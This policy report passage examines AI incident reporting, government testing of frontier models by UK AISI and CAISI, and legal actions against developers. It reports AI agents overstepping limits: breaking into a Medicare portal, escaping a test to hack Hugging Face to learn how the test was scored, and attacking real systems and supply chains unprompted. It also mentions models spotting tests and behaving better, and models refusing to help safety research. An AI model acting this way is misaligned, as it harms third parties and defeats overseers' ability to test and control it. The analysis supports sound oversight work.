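Even if SB 53 had applied, California would have learned very little from it. Arnold and Llerena say existing state laws require companies to report little more than an incident's date and a brief summary, and OpenAI's 21 July announcement already covered both. In July they listed what was still unknown, including whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before and how long it had taken to notice this one. OpenAI voluntarily answered both questions five weeks later.

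OpenAI also limited the independent account. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except in cases the report marks. But the investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, says that OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. Mission Local gives the start as 26 June, but both start dates are later than May, when staff first saw the problem.

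In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law said that the investigators worked unpaid and did not have all the relevant files. As a result, he said, "we don't know how deep that hack went into OpenAI systems". A government investigator with legal powers could have demanded the files. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation, and members of Congress have asked OpenAI for key records with little success.

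### Who knew what about the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI says its review found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of messages the government released to parliament in November.

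OpenAI did not know about the Medicare incident until it reviewed old training and test runs after the Hugging Face breach. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company told Australia on 10 September, in an email sent at 2.42 a.m. to an address where Services Australia, which runs Medicare, receives security tip-offs from the public.

Staff at Services Australia found OpenAI's email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and began checking the claim on Monday. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. It was one of at least four breaches involving Australian government websites, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

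The Australian public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice the breach and another 29 to tell Australia, and the government took the remaining 14 to tell the public. A strict reporting deadline could have removed most of the 29 days. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia would have shortened the initial delay.

OpenAI could report quickly when it saw an incident as a software flaw. Its agents had exploited a flaw in the internal service, and in July OpenAI told the service's maker about the flaw within a day of discovering the damage. Its email to Services Australia likewise described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for such reports. This probably helps explain why the email reached technicians long before it reached anyone who would treat the incident as an AI company breaking into a government system.

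Australian officials thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken any Australian law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian-language report relaying Australia's ABC. OpenAI did apologise publicly for the delay. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He promised to notify affected parties immediately in future. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and its task force is looking for gaps in the reporting rules.

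### Objections to wider disclosure

Developers worry that reports will reveal trade secrets, but existing rules already address this. The June order makes government access subject to confidentiality and intellectual property protections. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and employees' reports from the state's public records law. California officials must also consider trade secrets before sharing a report with other parts of government, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. Confidentiality answers the companies' objection fairly well, but it leaves the public unable to judge whether a reporting law works.

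Leaks are a more serious problem, since a file describing unfixed software flaws, or how a model got past its safeguards, would help an attacker. Governments could reduce the risk by inspecting the most sensitive records at the developer's offices, as METR's team did at OpenAI, instead of keeping copies. That team saw only what OpenAI agreed to show it, so an official inspector would need a legal right to see the rest.

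Reports are also useless if nobody who receives them can understand or act on them. The Medicare email is an example. A state emergency office may likewise have no one who can judge a summary of catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena accept that states often lack the expertise and resources for national security questions, and want them to share reports with the federal government. They are puzzled that some state laws restrict the sharing of what companies report about internal use. They also note that the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, so American officials could learn from reports filed in Brussels. Winter and Bullock reply that governments gain expertise by collecting and analysing reports, which is probably true, but only if the office already has technical staff.

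Short reporting deadlines might distract engineers who are still trying to contain an incident. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a detailed report once the incident is over, which would have suited both 2026 cases. A one-line notice on 12 August would have given Services Australia four more weeks to secure its portal.

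A reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems, because the company that searches hardest will have the most to report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went back through billions of runs, and it then had to apologise. Voluntary disclosure has the same drawback, because companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company couldn't avoid reporting by not looking, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, and Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. After a summer of embarrassing disclosures, OpenAI has an obvious interest in making its competitors disclose their problems too.

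## Testing frontier models: budgets, computing power and results

A government that tests a model itself doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do. UK AISI and CAISI both run such tests, often on models that developers share with them before release. UK AISI has published more detail about its cyber tests, so those tests are the best guide to what a government evaluation involves.

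### How a government evaluation runs

Testers first agree with the developer on what kind of access they will have. The public version of a model usually comes with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Testers leave the filters on to check whether the safeguards work, and turn them off to find out what the model could do for someone who got past them. According to OpenAI, UK AISI turned them off for a set of cyber tests in July 2026 "to measure underlying capability".

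The testers then choose a threat and turn it into tasks that a model can pass or fail. Cybersecurity suits this well because a computer can check whether an attack has worked. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the model must find data hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. UK AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks at four difficulty levels, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

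Each of these tasks tests one skill, but a real attack combines dozens of steps across several machines. UK AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In one of them, "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking full control of it. UK AISI estimates that the same work would take humans 20 hours.

The next step is elicitation, in which testers give the model software tools and let it work for a long time. They measure that time in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. On capture-the-flag tasks, UK AISI averages a model's results over five attempts and allows up to 50 million tokens for each attempt. On the range, it plots the number of completed steps against the tokens used, which shows whether a model that gets stuck early would go further with more time.

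Testers can easily score whether a model found the hidden data, but it is much harder to score whether an agent behaved safely along the way. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher about to join the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for this, even for an agent that books a flight. The agent may book the right flight but make a huge mistake in the process, and testers will miss it unless they check every step.

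Reviewing every step can take a lot of reading. Fifty million tokens are roughly 37 million words. Much of that is the model rereading its own earlier work, but even if only one percent were new, a reviewer would have about 370,000 words to read for a single attempt, as many as in four novels. UK AISI has released Transect, a free tool that helps testers follow an agent's work and decide which parts to read closely.

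Finally, the testers report what they found. The developer can use the results to strengthen its safeguards before release, and other agencies can prepare for what the model makes possible. The public may get a shorter version, though CAISI has published no results since June.

### What each step costs

Developers usually charge by the token, so the cost of running a test is fairly easy to estimate. If UK AISI ran all 95 tasks five times and used the full 50 million tokens every time, it would need about 24 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $120,000 at an illustrative price of $5 per million. Ten attempts at the range with 100 million tokens each would cost $5,000. The newest models can cost several times as much, but many attempts would end well before the limit, and a developer that gives testers free access absorbs the cost.

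At that price, a full round of cyber tests on one model costs less than a senior CAISI researcher's annual salary. Staff time is therefore probably the larger expense. Someone has to design the simulated network, make sure a model can't cheat, and replace the network when it becomes too easy. Biology tests take more staff time because an expert has to judge the answers, or supervise volunteers while they try harmless parts of the work in a laboratory.

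Some testing needs a lot of computing power. Testers have to run downloadable models on their own or rented chips. Researchers who suspect that a model is hiding an ability may want to retrain it, which an ordinary connection to the developer's servers doesn't allow. A small body like CAISI can realistically only rent or borrow a computing cluster. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to another department, possibly the Department of Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

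UK AISI is also trying to waste less computing power. Its free tool, optstop, helps testers decide when further runs are no longer worthwhile.

### British and American budgets

According to the Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, UK AISI is the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI, with an annual budget of about £66 million. The British government granted it £240 million in 2025 and in October 2026 promised a further £120 million.

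CAISI has received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that the 2026 deal gave NIST $55 million for AI research, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal IT upgrades. The loan covers two years, so Transformer estimates CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million.

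The loan explains most of the disagreement in the press about how far the United States is behind. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press says CAISI gets about one-eighth of the British budget. At the exchange rate the Indian Express used for UK AISI's salaries, £66 million is about $89 million. That is 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million with the loan, which matches Transformer's figure, and 8.9 times its $10 million without it. The Associated Press probably left out the loan and used a slightly lower British figure, since one-eighth implies a British budget of $80 million.

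CAISI may also have to pay the loan back. Since May 2025 the fund's managers have prioritized full repayment, although they still consider partial repayment for urgent cybersecurity and IT projects, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. If CAISI must repay it all, the loan will eventually cost it a whole year's appropriation.

Several proposals would reduce the gap. The table compares each with UK AISI's $89 million.

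| Funding for CAISI | Amount a year | UK AISI's budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | $10 million | 8.9 |
| 2026 appropriation and half the loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| House bill H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 4.4 |
| White House request for 2027 | $28 million | 3.2 |
| Representative Jay Obernolte's proposal | $100 million | 0.9 |

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials, outlines the White House request. The request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million, slightly more than the appropriation, to $28 million. The money would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats and for analysis of Chinese models. But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by 14 percent, from $844 million to $729 million. CAISI might then find it harder to borrow scientists from the rest of NIST.

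H.R. 9363, the bill to write CAISI into law, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte, who sponsors the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needs. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by House appropriators, currently $20 million.

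According to the House Science Committee Republicans' record, members voted to expand CAISI's work to include standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and assessments of how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Each of these would need specialists, and the sponsor already considered the $20 million too little.

The Senate's plans for CAISI are less clear. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the committee's spending bill, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate sum for CAISI. The committee's draft of the bill is dated 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December (The Vanguard USA, *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*, 2026). Such laws generally hold agencies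 to the previous year's funding, so CAISI cannot yet count on any of the proposed increases.

Developers can spend more than either government body on a single project. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software against such models, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. That exceeds UK AISI's annual budget and is at least ten times CAISI's appropriation. It also offers a comparison for Obernolte's $100 million, although it doesn't measure what Anthropic spends on testing, a figure developers seldom publish. A government doesn't need to match a developer's whole budget, because testing a model costs far less than training one. It needs enough money to test several developers' models at once, because their releases can overlap.

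### What UK AISI has found

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. UK AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. This checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts in UK AISI's first test and in 3 of 10 in a later one.

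Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate accurately. A model that completes the range 45 percent of the time would succeed three or fewer times in about 27 percent of ten-attempt tests, and six or more times in about 26 percent. Luck alone could explain the rise from three to six, but the success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change its estimates of what frontier models can do, so a government that tests a model only once may have tested a weaker version.

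Results from a range are also hard to compare with real life. A well-defended company has people and software watching for intruders, and a model that takes over a simulated network might not get far against them. The result does show that a model can keep a long attack going without help, which earlier models could not do on this range.

In July 2026 UK AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare an existing range with a new one. During the exercise some agents attacked real systems on the internet. According to the software developer Simon Willison, most of the reported incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two unauthorised actions. Both models were looking for ways to complete the task UK AISI had set.

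UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped. It wanted them to be able to download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker. OpenAI says the instructions identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet. UK AISI accepts that this may have contributed to the incident. Willison was surprised that UK AISI had not isolated the agents' network, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets once their filters were off.

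UK AISI says it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour, which is a fair point because testers might never have seen it on a sealed network. But the owners of the real systems hadn't agreed to take part. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident happened the same month, also during a hacking test, so government agencies need security engineers to contain the dangerous models they test as much as developers do. On 1 October UK AISI published an update on the changes it had made to its test environment and those it still had to make.

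In September it tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest released model, for similar behaviour, entirely in simulation. Astra attacked the simulated software supply chain, the outside code that a target relies on, without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web reported that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and Astra's cyber filters were off.

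OpenAI had reached a more reassuring conclusion in Astra's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI says Astra is better than Sol at doing only what it is authorised to do. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra's behaviour raised about half as many of the more serious warnings as Sol's.

Both findings could be right. Most of OpenAI's tasks were probably ordinary programming, where Astra may well behave better. UK AISI tested it on hacking, where leaving the permitted area is more likely to help a persistent model succeed. A hospital or a power company could have learned very little from OpenAI's average about how Astra behaves during an attack, which is a good argument for having a government tester even when the developer's own tests are much larger.

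### CAISI and the Chinese models

Much of CAISI's public work has been on Chinese models. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). When the testers used a common technique to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that distracted them from their task.

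CAISI doesn't need DeepSeek's permission for such tests because the company publishes its models for anyone to download. CAISI also has political support for the tests. Under the 2026 funding deal, NIST is to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, and the White House wants part of CAISI's proposed funding increase to be spent on Chinese models.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome of its tests. Gates and Szakal list America's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" among the aims of the extra money. A centre with that aim might choose benchmarks on which American models do well, or pay less attention to their faults. Other researchers can at least repeat the tests on the downloaded models, but not on unreleased American ones.

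The system cards of American models suggest that CAISI contributes less than UK AISI to making them safer. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. However, developers choose what their cards include, and CAISI may have reported problems that were classified or that the companies preferred not to mention. The difference is also about what one would expect given the two bodies' unequal budgets, so it is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's researchers.

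### Where governments know more

Governments have the advantage over developers when the details of a threat are secret. A developer can ask its model about nuclear weapon design, but few of its employees have the clearance to know whether the answers are right, or which harmless-looking details would most help someone build a weapon. Government weapons scientists have that knowledge, and in 2025 Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to build a classifier that distinguishes dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

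Governments' advantage is smaller in biology, because much of the relevant science is public and a developer can hire a virologist. Governments do know more about past weapons programmes and what hostile groups have tried, which helps testers choose realistic tasks. These matter because a model that can give correct textbook answers may be no use to an attacker whose main problem is getting equipment to work.

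Intelligence agencies know how foreign hackers operate and which weaknesses in important systems remain unrepaired. Developers can see how customers misuse their models, sometimes before any agency hears of it. UK AISI is well placed to combine both kinds of knowledge. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became its interim director, according to Transformer. CAISI is part of a civilian measurement institute, so it probably depends more on other agencies, such as the NSA, for secret information.

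### Where developers know more

Developers know far more than outside testers about how a model came to behave as it does. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes throughout its training, from the choice of data to how the company graded the model's work. An outside tester sees only the finished model. If the grading had taught Astra to look obedient whenever it expected to be checked, the tester might get the same good results and have no training records to compare them with.

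Developers also have much more evidence about everyday behaviour. OpenAI could draw on 54,000 tasks from its own offices, more than 400 times the number of runs in UK AISI's July exercise. A run on a cyber range is probably much longer than a typical coding task, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but the larger collection is more likely to include rare failures. UK AISI could not build a similar collection without the developer's records.

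The gap is widest for models that only the developer's staff can use. If H.R. 9363 passes with its amendments, CAISI will have to assess how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves, and most of the evidence for that is inside the companies. According to Transformer, the bill would let CAISI continue its current work with more stability and a little more money, so the centre would probably still have to ask the companies for that evidence.

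Alignment is hard for both sides to test. UK AISI tried by placing four frontier models in a simulated AI company as coding assistants and watching whether they would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, according to a summary by Nexairi Mentis. But two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5, often refused to help with the research, which would hinder a safety team that relied on them.

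### What more money would not fix

A test is only useful while some models fail it. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* recounts that UK AISI has been building harder cyber tests since 2023, starting with questions in a chat window, then capture-the-flag challenges, then cyber ranges. Models have kept catching up, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 do too well in UK AISI's test environment for it to show the limits of their ability.

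Harder tests exist. The private evaluator Irregular gives models objectives to achieve against current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra did much better than the earlier model on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither solved any in the top tier. A government could pay for tests like these, but a model that succeeds may have found a real weakness in a product that people use, which the testers then have to keep secret until the manufacturer repairs it. Models will probably also learn to pass the harder tests, so paying for them would help only for a while.

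Some models may recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what its results for Astra can show. UK AISI tried to avoid the problem in its sabotage study, and according to Nexairi Mentis the four models tested couldn't reliably tell its scenarios from real use. That makes the result more convincing for those models, but a more capable model might notice details that they missed and might not mention them.

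Time is a separate constraint. The June executive order allows 30 days, which is enough to run existing tests several times but hardly enough to build a new range for an ability that nobody expected. Hiring more people would help only up to a point, since they can't start studying a model until it arrives. The developer may also keep training the model during testing, and Mythos Preview's two sets of results show how much a later checkpoint might matter.

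The hardest limit on testing is that finding a danger is much easier than showing that there isn't one. A single successful attack on a cyber range proves that a model can carry one out, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers didn't draw out the model's full abilities. Epoch AI reports that some people think the worries about Mythos are exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos Preview on various cyber tests and its release did not lead to a catastrophe. But the lack of a catastrophe mostly shows how people used GPT-5.5 in its first months, when its safeguards were on and defenders were paying attention.

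Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. In 122 runs, testers would have about a 99 percent chance of never seeing the failure. If the public gave the model a million tasks a day, the failure would happen about 100 times a day. Testers would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. At 50 million tokens a run and the illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, testing one model for this one kind of failure would cost $7.5 million, three-quarters of CAISI's appropriation.

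A richer agency could afford those runs, but they would cover only situations its testers had thought of. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff had not planned for an agent that would break into another company's servers to find out how its test was scored.

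## From a test result to a binding decision

A test result doesn't oblige a developer to do anything unless an official has the legal power to act on it. That official also needs a standard for judging how much danger is too much, and the developer needs a way to contest the decision. In June 2026 the US government forced a developer to withdraw two models, although it had no published standard for doing so. The EU has both rules and powers, but by early December it had only asked questions. Britain has strong testers but no frontier AI statute.

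### How Anthropic's newest models went offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards to stop people using it for hacking. Two days later Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic, reportedly warned the White House that users might be able to get past those safeguards. Senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays an account by Politico.

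At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic did not take them down by the deadline. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

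The two sides still disagree about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, played down the risk and refused to fix the flaw, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Officials told Politico that the order was a last resort (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other models had them too. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, thought the information Fable gave away was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

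### The legal basis

Lutnick used a power meant for exports, the Commerce Department's "is-informed" letter. The letter privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Commerce has often used such letters to stop chip sales to specific Chinese buyers, sometimes before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

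The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

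Both grounds were a stretch. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights (the numbers that training produces) or its source code, as controlled technology. Most of Anthropic's customers also never receive a copy of the model. They use it over the internet, and Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote access to software was not an export. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it lacked that power. The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign national.

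An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the restriction soon afterwards, which probably left the court little to decide. The question of Commerce's authority may stay open until the government uses the power again.

### How little CAISI's tests counted

CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, reportedly knew what the model could do. Transformer nevertheless concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. It repeats Politico's list of seven officials who took part in the early White House discussions, none of whom worked at CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, three days after the order.

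The government gives a different account. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls. In July he told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He also said the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

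Both accounts could be accurate if officials saw CAISI's results and then decided mainly for other reasons. Even a published summary of the results would show whether CAISI considered the flaw dangerous, but in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

Funding follows the same pattern as influence. BIS has asked Congress for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. The request is 30 times CAISI's appropriation, although BIS also has to police chips and many other goods.

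### How the restriction ended

Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to the company that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence, Tech Policy Press reported. The exemption covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was releasing its next models to a small group first, at the government's request.

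Four days later Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, ending a standoff that had lasted 18 days by the count of Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach "volatile". Another developer could learn from the episode to stay on good terms with the White House, but not how secure its safeguards had to be to avoid the same treatment.

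### The case for executive discretion, and against it

The best argument for acting this way is speed. The government went from Amazon's warning to a worldwide shutdown in less than two days, which an agency that had to publish a draft rule and wait for comments could not have done. If the flaw did give attackers a powerful hacking tool, each day of delay would have mattered. Officials also worried that people in China could use the model or copy it by training their own models on its answers.

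Sending the letter privately was also useful, because a public explanation of how to get past Fable's safeguards would have told attackers what to do. Kessler added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary testing route in the executive order of 2 June. Voluntary testing probably works better when companies could face consequences for refusing.

In *Presidential Regulation*, legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman explain the drawbacks of such speed. They describe presidents of both parties regulating the economy directly, under powers over national security, foreign affairs and emergencies. This method involves fewer internal procedures than ordinary rulemaking, and courts review it less closely. They consider the result "less transparent, less accountable, and less stable" than a statute or an agency's rule. In *Regulating AI Well Requires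 Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) apply this description to the June order, though the order isn't a pure example because a cabinet secretary signed it. The description fits well, since the public learned of the order from Anthropic, not the government, and the policy lasted less than three weeks.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised further objections in June. It argued that a company can only obey a rule it knows about in advance, and hardly anyone had expected export controls on a model. It also argued that the government should treat similar cases alike. Other developers offered models with advanced hacking abilities, so if those abilities were the reason for the order to Anthropic, the government should have written to them too. OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

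By October the Cato Institute was more worried about threats. Emil Michael is vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House AI task force announced on 4 October ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). He has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato warns that a president could use this power to punish a company for its model's political slant. Cato overstates its case when it says companies have no recourse, given the customer's lawsuit, but a court can do little about an order that lasts 18 days and gives few reasons.

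The need to act quickly justifies the government's action on 12 June better than it justifies what followed. Officials might reasonably act on incomplete evidence for a few days, but by the second week CAISI could have tested the flaw properly, compared it across models and told Anthropic what it had to fix. Officials could also keep the method of attack secret without hiding the standard. Some of the companies seem to agree. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) relays a Politico report that AI executives who had supported deregulation now wanted a formal framework.

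### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has also begun to look at frontier developers. The Cato Institute cites reports that the FTC is investigating OpenAI over the loss of control that led to the Hugging Face breach. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covered the industry more widely, including Anthropic.

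The FTC's main power is over unfair or deceptive business practices. It could act against a developer that misled customers about its safeguards, but a developer that honestly described a dangerous model might not have deceived anyone. The FTC also does not approve products before release. It has considered treating ideological bias in a model as a form of deception, which has little to do with safety.

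Ramzanali and Lenhart would count such cases as "regulatory debt", their name for the problems that build up when a government stretches old laws to cover new technology. In the 1990s, the FTC used the same general power on internet companies because Congress had not passed a broad privacy law.

### Europe's powers and its first investigations

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models have been in force since 2 August 2026. The EU AI Office can ask a developer for documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model. It can then require the developer to correct a problem and, as a last resort, take the model off the market. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the maximum under California's SB 53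 is $1 million per violation.

So far the Commission has taken only the first step. In late August the AI Office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

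Those first letters may have been less forceful than they sounded. Mondaq describes formal requests as legally binding, but these letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. The companies answered, and the AI Office was still studying their replies in November.

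In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's escapes. It sent both companies more questions on 6 November, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

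Formal investigations now look likely. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission plans to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December, though it may wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission has not announced any fine against a developer of general-purpose models or any finding that one has broken the Act.

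Any case over the Hugging Face breach would have to settle whether the Act applies. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so some lawyers think it doesn't. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official argues that the Act does apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission.

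Another possible route, mentioned by Bloomberg, is to treat the escapes as evidence that the developers assessed their risks badly during internal research. This might be easier to defend if the models were already on sale in Europe, because a developer has to keep assessing those. For an unreleased model, the Commission would still have to explain why the exemption didn't apply.

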